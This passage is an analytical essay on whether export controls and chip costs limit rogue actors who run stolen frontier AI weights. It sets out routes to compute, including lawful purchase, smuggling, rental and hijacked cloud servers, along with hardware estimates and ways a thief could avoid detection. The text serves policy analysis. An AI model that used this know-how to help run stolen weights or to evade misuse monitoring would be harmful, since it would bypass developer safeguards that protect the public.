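# Do Export Controls and Hardware Costs Stop Rogue Actors from Running a Stolen Frontier AI Model at Scale?

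## What a thief needs besides the stolen weights

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer usually keeps it on servers and sells access, so the developer can refuse requests, close accounts and watch for misuse. The model itself is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer or those checks.

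Running a stolen model still takes special chips, which often cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and the US government restricts where companies may sell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first broad rule on these chips in October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim was to limit the computing power that companies based in China can get for building and running frontier models. Stolen models were not the main worry, and people who have thought about it disagree on whether the rules and chip prices also limit what a thief can do.

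Suppose a dozen people have copied a frontier model's files from a developer's network. The files would probably fit on one or two external hard drives. The group has some money, two or three good programmers and ordinary laptops, but no data center. What can they do with the files, and would chip export controls or hardware costs stop them?

### Running a model and training one

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, the computer passes the text so far through the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, which produces a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers call this inference, and it requires roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight used.

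An ordinary processor does this arithmetic slowly. Accelerators, also called GPUs, are chips built for it, and Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB300 are the main examples. An H100 can do about a thousand trillion operations a second. Inference is often limited by how fast the chip can read the weights, though, rather than by how fast it does arithmetic. The chip must read every weight it uses for each token, so the weights need to sit in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to the accelerator. If they spill over into the computer's ordinary memory, the model still runs, but much more slowly. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token needs only a small part of the weights. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, since the next token may need a different part. A frontier model's weights don't fit on one accelerator, so a working copy is spread over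 several that are wired closely together.

Training uses the same arithmetic, but far more of it. For each token of training text, the computer makes a prediction, compares it with the actual next token, and works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. It does this for trillions of tokens. In 2025, US regulators set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for the most powerful models. A single H100 at full speed would take about 3,200 years to complete a training run of that size. Ten thousand H100s would take about four months, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed.

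If the finished model uses 100 billion weights for each token, a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, and the training run took as much arithmetic as writing 500 trillion tokens. One session writing 50 tokens a second, day and night, would need more than 300,000 years to write that many. This comparison somewhat understates the arithmetic inference needs, since a model also processes the text it reads, and a session working on a long task may read far more than it writes. The gap is still enormous, and the thief avoids the training cost because the developer has already paid it.

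The accelerators in a training run also have to work as one tightly connected machine because they constantly exchange results, whereas copies of a finished model can run independently of each other.

### "At all" and "at scale"

The saving shrinks as use grows. A hundred thousand sessions at the speed above would generate those 500 trillion tokens in a little over three years, which is why companies with many customers need large numbers of accelerators just to serve them. Whether a thief can run the model therefore depends on the scale of use.

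We can measure the scale of an operation by the number of agents running at once and the number of tokens they produce in a day. An agent is one continuously running session of the model working on a task. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes about 4.3 million tokens a day, or roughly three million words, so a thousand agents write 4.3 billion tokens a day.

A group runs a stolen model *at all* if it can keep one agent or a handful going at a usable speed, which means a few million to a few tens of millions of tokens a day. It runs the model *at scale* when it keeps thousands of agents going at once and produces billions of tokens a day. Dozens or hundreds of agents fall in between. These cut-offs are a convention and could reasonably be a few times higher or lower.

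The number of agents and their speed are both necessary because either can mislead alone. A thousand agents running at five tokens a second produce the same amount of text as a hundred at fifty. Counting agents is also better than counting copies of the weights loaded into memory, because accelerators that hold one copy can usually serve several agents at once. The smallest setup that can run a model may therefore run more than one agent.

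A barrier can prevent a thief from running a stolen model at scale without preventing the thief from running it at all. It's quite possible that nothing in the chip trade stops a determined group from running the model, but that the same group could never run it at scale. People who disagree about whether export controls work may therefore each be right about one of these cases.

### Four kinds of rogue actor

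A rogue actor here is anyone who would run a stolen model to do harm. The dozen people with the hard drive could be any of several kinds of rogue actor, and how hard it is to get the chips depends on which kind they are.

A person acting alone usually has thousands of dollars in savings, and occasionally hundreds of thousands. Skill varies more than money does. The person might be a hobbyist who got the files from someone else, or an engineer who used to work on the model and knows how to run it better than almost anybody. Either way, the person is subject to ordinary law, and the police would investigate if they knew.

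Criminal groups, particularly ransomware groups, can have millions of dollars, and they can hire people with the skills they lack. They are subject to some country's law too, but often choose a country whose police leave them alone as long as the victims are elsewhere. Because they want a profit, they will buy accelerators if the crime earns more than the accelerators cost.

Terrorist groups range from a few friends with no money to organizations that hold territory and collect taxes. Few have had much computing skill, but they may be able to recruit people who do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited trained chemists. These groups stand out legally because many governments forbid banks and companies to deal with them at all, so even a group with plenty of money can have trouble spending it.

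A hostile government may not be limited by money or engineers, and its own law does not forbid what it decides to do. It may already own data centers, in which case the scene with the hard drive does not fit it well. These governments differ greatly, since China has large technology companies and its own chipmakers while North Korea has nothing comparable. However, hostile governments are the only kind of rogue actor that US chip controls single out by country.

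### The licence rule on physical chips

Under US export controls, a seller must get a licence from BIS before shipping a covered chip to certain places or buyers. The main measure of whether a chip is covered is its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is about 1,000 times 16, or 16,000. A second measure, performance density, relates TPP to the chip's physical size. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the two main entries on the US control list as 3A090, for the chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. The H100, H200 and GB300 are all covered.

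The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the current country list in an interim rule that it published on November 19, 2026, and that took effect the same day. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which sellers need a licence whoever the buyer is, because the US government thinks too many chips pass through them to China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the total at about 45 countries. Most of the others come from three existing BIS lists, which cover countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. The rule also covers data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

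Needing a licence is not the same as being unable to buy. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sets out how BIS judges applications for most destinations, and the National Law Review (2026) does so for the five new ones. Put together, the position in December 2026 is this:

| Where the chip goes, and for whom | Licence needed? | How BIS judges an application |
|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, chips up to the H200 class | Yes | Case by case, with conditions |
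| China or Macau, faster chips | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Any other country, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a place named above | Yes | Presumes refusal in most cases |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
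| The United Arab Emirates and the remaining listed countries | Yes, except for some pre-approved buyers in the Emirates | Presumes approval |
| Everywhere else, such as Germany or Japan | No | |

The exception for US-headquartered buyers applies only to the five new countries. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The headquarters test in the fourth row, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence anywhere in the world, is older. BIS introduced it in November 2023 and restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

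The rule has loosened for China itself. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a license for any chip of this class. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. These include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who its own customers are, including those who would use the chips remotely.

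Actual shipments have since differed from what the law permits. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November its finance chief said that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Beijing also restricts the imports, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Still, several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

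BIS still presumes it will refuse export licenses for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, which includes the GB300. Congress may soon put that into law. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that lawmakers had agreed to attach a measure to the annual defense bill that would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill had not yet passed. The measure would take the decision away from the administration.

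In the table, the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters decide whether a seller needs a licence, and the buyer's intentions are not a factor. This produces odd results if one reads the rule as a defense against thieves. A seller needs a licence to supply an H100 to the German subsidiary of a Chinese supermarket chain, but not to a German extortion gang. A sale to someone in Ohio doesn't need one either, because a sale inside the United States isn't an export.

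US export law also restricts particular end users and end uses, and these restrictions, as Legal 500 notes in connection with the Emirates, apply even where the chip rule allows a sale. They cover, among other things, work on weapons of mass destruction and parties the government has listed by name, including designated terrorists. But they depend on the seller knowing, or having reason to know, who the buyer is and what the chips are for. They are a real obstacle to a listed organization that buys under its own name, but they do very little to stop an unknown buyer with a stolen model. The remaining obstacles for that buyer are the price of the chips and whatever care the seller takes.

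### The withdrawn control on weights

US export law also briefly covered the weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and created a new control-list entry, 4E091, for model weights. The entry covered closed models, whose weights the developer had not published, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors.

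Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that same month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A later rule, dated November 19, 2026, formally removed entry 4E091 and the worldwide licensing scheme, according to Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight. The US control list now has no separate entry for model weights.

Dropping the export control on weights probably changes little about theft. The control would have required a developer or cloud company to get a licence before sending weights abroad, but a thief would not have applied for one. Stealing the files is still a crime under computer intrusion and trade secret laws. But prosecutors have lost a possible extra charge, and companies have lost a legal reason to track where their weights are.

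Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them for anyone to download, and that export controls can then help only if they apply at the right chokepoints. Stolen weights are in much the same position, except that fewer people have them. A licence requirement can't bring the files back, but the government can still impose one on the hardware.

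## The view that chips limit what a thief can do

People who think chips limit the damage from model theft point out that someone still has to buy or rent accelerators to run the stolen model. Some add that export controls make accelerators harder to get. The strongest version of this view accepts that a thief can get the model running but holds that the operation will stay small, because the cost of running it grows with use and stealing the weights does not reduce that cost.

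### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, set out the reasoning most fully in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). When he wrote it, employees at AI companies were telling reporters that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's brought only modest gains. (Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown with its reasoning model o1 that a model did better on hard mathematics problems when it used more computation on each one. Ord asked what would follow if developers kept increasing the computation used to run models but mostly stopped increasing the computation used to train them.

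He relied on a rule of thumb that using ten times more computing to run a model improves it about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. A model that was cheap to train can therefore match an expensively trained one that answers quickly, if it thinks for a hundred times as long. The expensively trained model is the better one to steal, because its developer has already paid for its ability. Much of the other model's ability comes from its long thinking, which the thief would have to pay for with every question.

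Ord then supposed that training stays at about GPT-4's level while the computing used to run the model grows a hundredfold. Stealing the model would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord estimated was falling about fourfold a year. He expected that a thief running it on anything like the scale of the leading commercial models would pay far more to run it than it had cost to train.

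### The cost formula

For a thief, the formula is:

*total cost = cost of theft + number of uses × cost per use*

The formula for a developer's costs replaces the cost of theft with the cost of training. Ord approximates the computing for pre-training as *N* × *D*, the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Running the model takes *d* × *N* × *I*, where *d* is the number of answers and *I* is the number of tokens in each. Because *N* appears in both, running the model takes more computing than pre-training once it has written more tokens than it read in training. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, so the two are equal at ten billion answers. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, they are equal at 100 million answers.

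Suppose training cost $100 million, one of these long answers costs $1, and the theft cost $2 million. These prices are invented, but they reproduce Ord's crossover.

| Answers | Running cost | Thief's total | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $2.001 million | $100.001 million |
| 2 million | $2 million | $4 million | $102 million |
| 100 million | $100 million | $102 million | $200 million |
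| 10 billion | $10 billion | $10.002 billion | $10.1 billion |

After two million answers, the cost of running the model equals the cost of the theft. After ten billion, stealing the model has saved the thief only about 1%.

A thousand agents writing 50 tokens a second would need about 46 days to produce two million answers of this length, and more than six years to produce 100 million. An operation of this size counts as running the model at scale in the sense used here, though it is far smaller than the commercial use Ord had in mind. At the invented price it would cost about $16 million a year, which a lone person and most terrorist groups could not afford, but a government and perhaps a rich ransomware gang could.

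The crossover also depends a lot on the model. In the earlier comparison between training and inference, it came at 500 trillion tokens, fifty times Ord's figure. A mixture-of-experts model is cheap to run relative to its training cost, so a thief keeps the advantage for longer.

The formula measures how good a bargain the theft is, not how much harm the thief can do. A thief who saves 1% might do enormous harm with the ten billion answers. The formula implies a limit on harm only if the thief's money or chips are also limited. Ord points out that if each answer takes a hundred times more computing, a developer's chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, and the same would apply to a thief's chips. Export controls could then work either by raising the thief's cost per use or by capping the number of uses, however much the thief is willing to pay.

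### If training does not plateau

Ord said he did not know whether pre-training had stopped growing or only slowed. The October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) raised the assumed plateau from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's. It also softened the conclusion to the claim that scaling up inference compute "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights. Because the assumed plateau rose within a year, it is hard to distinguish from slower growth.

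Theft becomes a better bargain as training budgets grow. According to Ord's own appendix, developers who spend ten times more on training usually make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times more text. The thief then avoids a training bill ten times larger, while the cost of running the model triples.

I think the most serious objection holds even if pre-training has stalled.

 

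Extra computing on a question only helps a model that has learned to use it. Ord notes that most methods reach a point past which more computing adds nothing, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computing would probably waste most of it. Reasoning models learn to use extra computing in later stages of training, and that ability is stored in their weights. Someone who steals a reasoning model therefore gets an ability that no number of accelerators would give to an ordinary model.

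Developers may also be able to build the gains from long thinking into the weights, by training a new model to give the old model's answers without the long thinking and then repeating the process. DeepMind did something similar with its Go program AlphaGo Zero, which reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it didn't. Ord thought it unclear whether this would work for language models, and in October 2025 he wrote that no company had yet been seen to succeed with it. If it does work, a thief would need only a few tokens for answers that used to take thousands.

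The revised version also makes an exception for thieves who need only a few very good answers, such as information that would help someone get chemical or biological weapons. Ord thinks the shift toward using more computing power when a model answers questions may raise this risk, since heavy spending on a single question makes more models good enough. The top row of the table covers this case, with a thousand answers costing a thousand dollars.

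### Economies of scale

A machine that holds a model costs the same per hour whether it serves one session or dozens, so a thief with a few users pays for a lot of idle capacity. A large provider has enough customers to keep its machines full, and it can also negotiate lower prices for chips and electricity.

If each answer cost the thief in the example three times what it cost the developer, the thief would have spent more in total than the developer after about 49 million answers, even counting the $100 million the developer paid to train the model.

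In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee applies this to governments. He argues that a state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. Even if the model were unreleased, he expects its developer would release it and undercut the thief. The post is short and, by his own account, hasty, but its reasoning is sound for a thief who wants to sell access.

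Most of the other motives on Banerjee's list don't involve customers. A thief might strip out the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, sell the files to another government, or post them online for ideological reasons. A government might also steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Chips would matter again in that case, since such research would probably use a great many agents. Banerjee worries much more about governments than about small groups, which he thinks are unlikely to manage the theft.

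### Computing power as a limit on deployment

Several others who hold this view are thinking of China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND said that a company in a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million. A competitor with ten times the computing power has, in effect, ten times as many AI agents working for it. Reasoning models make the shortage worse, because a question that takes ten seconds instead of one ties up the chips ten times as long.

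Heim was mostly talking about models that Chinese companies had built themselves, but a thief is in much the same position as a company that has caught up, with a good model and too few chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year and that the United States would keep its lead in the number and quality of its chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise found that China still had "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment".

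*Why America Wins*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the idea directly to theft. In it, China steals both finished weights and the secrets of how American companies train their models, but a lack of computing power keeps it three to six months behind through 2028. The scenario is a considered guess about a race between two countries, and it gives little indication of how much damage the country in second place could do with what it stole.

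US officials have used similar reasoning to justify the controls. In 2024, BIS cited threats from "both AI training and inference at scale", as quoted in Puri's *Small models, big threats* (2026). That year the US also extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. Heim expected this to hurt deployment more than training, because running a model depends more on memory, though he didn't think that reason appeared in the rule's text.

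In the same interview, Heim called stealing weights a shortcut that can reduce or even bypass the need for GPUs. He thought that leaks from AI companies completely undermined the export controls. This is compatible with his remarks on deployment if a thief no longer needs chips for training but still lacks enough to serve many users. But it means that one of the best-known experts on chip controls did not regard them as a safeguard against theft.

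### Treating chips like uranium

The main case for this view with terrorists in mind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that powerful countries can deter each other but can't reliably deter terrorists, so they all have an interest in keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands. They propose three barriers: control of the chips, protection of the weights, and safeguards at AI companies that detect misuse.

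One proposal for controlling chips borrows from the way governments handle enriched uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. It says governments should know where every high-end AI chip is and stop smugglers from getting them to rogue actors. The measures include ownership records, data center inspections, tamper-evident cameras, checks that owners really have scrapped old chips, and chips that can report their location. Some of the chip features would need only a software update.

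The chip barrier matters more because the authors consider it implausible that companies could protect weights from a superpower. They recommend aiming for security that would stop terrorists. If weights leak anyway, control of the chips should keep a terrorist group or a small rogue state from assembling much computing power, though the authors don't expect it to stop China.

This is an argument for a system that does not exist. The current licence rule does not even cover sales inside the United States. Nuclear controls also work partly because a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, and that amount is hard to get. Running a model takes a minimum number of chips too, but how hard it is to stop someone from getting them depends on that number, which has to be measured.

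### The premises

The arguments differ, but to conclude that chip scarcity limits the harm from a stolen frontier model, one needs all of the following:

1. The harm takes volume. A thief who wants to do serious damage must need many agents or billions of tokens.
2. Chips stay scarce for the thief. The price, the export controls or both must keep the thief from getting enough of them, and must go on doing so.
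3. Someone watches rented computing. Otherwise a thief who can't buy chips could rent them.

Ord's exception for chemical and biological weapons directly challenges the idea that a thief needs to run a model at high volume. Puri also challenges it, estimating that ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, could run any of the disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns he studied. But his estimates are for small models that anyone can download, so they are better evidence of how little hardware some crimes need than of what a stolen frontier model would add.

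Heim argued that chip smuggling continues but that large volumes are much harder to get. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes a grey market that is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and argues that people will get around any single point of control. It proposes adding limits on who can use frontier models, at what scale and through which cloud companies. Falling prices and more efficient models may also make scarcity less of an obstacle over time.

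Monitoring of rented computing may be the weakest of the three. Heim pointed out that a government may know where the chips are without knowing who is using them, or for what. He thought American cloud companies could help by checking their customers' identities and tracking large-scale use. But a thief who runs a finished model may not look like a large-scale user. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes governments' current oversight of computing power as "a governance of training". Ord's revised version adds that inference can be spread across many locations and providers, and concludes that customer checks, data center monitoring and chip export controls are all likely to become less effective. The shift towards inference may therefore raise the thief's running costs while making it easier to buy the computing unnoticed.

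## The view that a thief needs too few chips to be stopped

People who doubt that the need for chips protects against theft can accept Ord's cost formula and apply it to a small number of uses. A thief who wants a thousand answers rather than ten billion pays very little to run the model, and needs so few accelerators that nobody is likely to notice they are missing.

The argument has five steps. Running a trained model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. A few copies of the model are enough to cause some grave harms. The world has millions of accelerators, so a few dozen can change hands without attracting attention. A thief can buy them legally, buy them on the black market, rent them or break into someone else's machines, so defenders have to block all four routes. Finally, export rules apply to particular countries and companies, so a criminal who lives elsewhere may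 be able to buy the chips without breaking the rules.

### What a thief gains, according to RAND

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues who interviewed 32 experts on security and AI, made the case for the first step. The report is about how developers can prevent theft, and it discusses computing power only to explain why it focuses on the weights rather than the code or the training data.

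Anyone who wants to produce such weights from scratch needs a vast amount of computing. RAND gives thousands of GPU-years for GPT-4, at a reported $78 million, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They also need the training data and the developer's improvements to training methods. A thief needs only two things besides the weights. One is the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from the files. The other is computing power for inference, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND concludes that abuse without restrictions or monitoring is then "eminently feasible". (The report converts the price to $0.0065 per word, which must be a slip for per thousand words.)

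In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo went further and called the computing cost negligible. He said a thief would also need some understanding of machine learning, but that this is minor compared with producing the weights. He thought a thief could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and based this partly on Llama, which leaked in 2023, when Meta was already giving it to almost anyone who asked.

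Whether half a cent is negligible depends on the number of tokens. One agent writing 50 tokens a second would cost about $22 a day, and a thousand agents nearly $8 million a year. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy 15.6 trillion tokens. By Ord's formula, running costs overtake training costs at ten trillion tokens, so he and Nevo hardly disagree about the arithmetic but have different thieves in mind. RAND thanks Heim for helping with the report, though he thinks that a shortage of chips holds back deployment.

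Half a cent per thousand tokens is also roughly what the model costs to run on a machine with plenty of users. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, tested a setup closer to a thief's when it ran Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen frontier model. The machine cost $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. Each thousand tokens would cost about 36 cents if the thief ran only one agent writing 50 tokens a second. The thief would have to keep about seventy agents busy to bring that down to RAND's half a cent.

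But a thief who wants a few answers needs to rent the chips only briefly, and many people could afford $1,536 for a day or about $3,000 for a weekend. Buying is harder, since 32 H100s at the 2022 release price of $34,000 each would cost about $1.1 million, not including servers. A lone person could rarely pay that, although a successful ransomware gang could.

### Harms that need only a few copies

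Nevo worries most about biological harm. He said in 2024 that no other technology could kill as many people, and that language models were on the verge of giving useful advice on research protocols, though it was unclear how much difference this would make. Someone planning a biological attack would ask questions over weeks or months, and even a single agent would write far more than they could read.

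People have since tried to misuse commercial models in this way. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that users had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts, but it could not have detected these users if they had been running a stolen copy.

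Puri's simulations suggest that some lesser crimes also need little hardware. But a thief who needs only one result, such as a working attack, may still have to run many agents and generate many tokens to get it. Ord notes that extra computing helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, or where a task has many steps. Searching software for a flaw is such a task, because the model can try thousands of approaches and test each one. Extra computing may add less to advice on a laboratory protocol, which is harder to check without doing the experiment. The thief would also need materials and skilled people, which chips can't provide.

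### A few dozen chips among millions

Heim said that training a model may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but the result is just a file. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that frontier projects now use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer therefore needs several hundred to several thousand times as many chips as the 32 H100s in Hyperstack's test.

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's, so 32 chips are about one in 300,000 of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, also estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s. Google, Meta and many other owners around the world had the rest.

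Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be enough for about 20,000 machines of the size Hyperstack used. If officials missed that many chips, they are unlikely to catch every order for 32. The comparison is imperfect because those smugglers supplied a large market with established buyers, and a small criminal group may not know any of the people involved.

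### Any one route is enough

All four routes exist in some form, though they suit different thieves. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the export limits as applying to "China and other countries of concern", so lawful purchase may suit the German extortion gang in the earlier example.

A thief who hijacks servers does not have to buy chips. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, Google's threat analysts have seen criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own AI models there, at the victim's expense. One case involved a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. John Hultquist, who leads the analysts, said this was the best time for hackers to break in unnoticed, because businesses are only starting to work out how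 much AI they will use. Criminals also sell stolen accounts for commercial models at discounts of up to 97%, but these accounts don't provide the servers a thief needs to run stolen weights.

Having several routes to chips makes a thief harder to stop. Suppose defenders block each of the four routes 80% of the time, independently of the others. They would block all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), so a thief who tries all four would get chips about 59% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates of how well real controls work.

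| Defenders block each route | Defenders block all four | Thief gets chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 6% | 94% |
| 80% | 41% | 59% |
| 90% | 66% | 34% |
| 95% | 81% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 4% |

To keep chips from the thief 80% of the time, defenders would have to block each of the four routes almost 95% of the time. If one route is fully open, as lawful purchase may be for the German gang, the thief can still get chips even when the other three are blocked.

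Nevo applies the same arithmetic to insiders. If a developer is 98% confident that each of 50 employees with access to the weights won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is a little over a third. He also points out that multiplication helps defenders who use several layers of defense, since an attacker has to get through every one. The difficulty of getting chips adds a second layer. If a developer's security stops 80% of thefts and the chip barrier stops 41% of the remaining thieves, about 12% of attempts end with a running model, compared with 20% if chips were freely available.

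The four routes are almost certainly not independent, though. A thief with money, patience and a plausible company can try all four, while a thief without these may fail at every one. Suppose half of all thieves are too clumsy to succeed on any route, and the defenders block the other half 60% of the time on each route, independently. The defenders still block 80% of thieves on each route overall, but they now block all four routes about 56% of the time. If a thief who fails on one route always fails on the others, the figure rises to 80%.

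Dependence between the routes can also help the thief. An agency with few investigators may neglect rentals while it pursues smugglers, and a tighter rule on sales may create more business for the black market. In the most extreme case, defenders who block each route 80% of the time would block all four only 20% of the time. If the links between the routes are unknown, the chance of blocking all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

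### The reply: some chips are not enough for scale

Those who think chips limit the harm can grant that a determined group will probably find 32 GPUs, but still argue that an operation with thousands of agents would be much harder to equip. Heim said that large volumes of chips are much harder to smuggle, and the same is probably true of the other routes. A seller may ask many more questions about an order for four hundred servers than about an order for four. A company would notice if intruders took over a whole data center, though it may not notice them on a few of its machines.

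So the chance of blocking a route depends on the size of the order. If the defenders stop 80% of small attempts on each route and 98% of large ones, they have a 41% chance of keeping a small thief from getting chips and a 92% chance of stopping a large one, again assuming independence. The same controls could be weak against a small group and quite strong against a large operation.

Each attempt also has drawbacks for the thief. A black-market seller may charge more, or take the money and deliver nothing. The thief has to copy the stolen weights onto a hijacked server before using it, and can lose access as soon as the owner notices. An attempt may also end in arrest. Suppose the thief tries the four routes in turn, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a 20% chance of arrest and a 60% chance of harmless failure. The thief then has about a 44% chance of getting chips, down from 59%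 without the risk of arrest, and a 44% chance of being arrested. That risk would deter many criminals, but perhaps not someone who expects to die in the attack, and a buyer whose purchase is legal doesn't face it.

Scale can expose a thief in other ways. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any public service it suspects of running the stolen weights. The developer can't run this test if the thief keeps the model private.

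Delay is the hardest of these burdens to judge. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once better ones appear, Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. A country in an economic race loses some of the benefit, though the theft might still put it years ahead of where it would have been. For someone who wants to do one terrible thing, a better model appearing a few months later makes no difference. But defenders may be able to use the delay, for instance by using a better model to fix software flaws that the stolen one could have found.

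### Where the two views part

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Most of them would accept that a thief saves the cost of training, that a few agents are cheap to run and that many agents are not. They disagree, or would if pressed, on these points:

- How many agents the worst harms take. If one agent's advice over several weeks can make the difference in a biological attack, chip scarcity hardly matters for that harm. It matters much more for AI research or hacking on a large scale, which may take thousands.
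- How many chips a working copy needs. A need for 32 GPUs is easy to hide. If future frontier models needed thousands just to run, officials could watch for purchases that large, and the comparison with uranium would fit much better.
- Whether the people who can steal the weights are also the people who lack chips. Banerjee expects governments to be the likely thieves, and some of them already own data centers. The argument from a few chips matters most if small groups can carry out the theft themselves or get the files from someone who did. RAND's experts found many of the possible attacks widely accessible, but they were judging them against a company with ordinary security.
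- Whether longer thinking favors the thief or the controls. Ord's main argument is that it raises the thief's costs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that it also narrows the gap between closed models and freely available ones, so malicious actors may be able to skip the theft.
- How closely the routes are linked, and whether anyone can block small orders on all of them. A check on large customers might do a lot against an operation with thousands of agents and nothing against one with ten.
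- What a delay of several months is worth, which depends on the thief's aim and on what the defenders do in the meantime.

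## How much hardware one running copy needs

A thief needs at least enough chips to hold the stolen model in memory, and the speed of those chips determines how much text they can generate.

Developers of closed models don't publish their size, so Kimi K3 again stands in for the stolen model. When Moonshot AI released K3's weights in July 2026, it performed nearly as well as the best closed models. According to *Kimi K3*, the company's page accompanying the weights, it scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, scoring 43.5 to Fable 5's 53.3.

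### Holding the weights

*memory for the weights, in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

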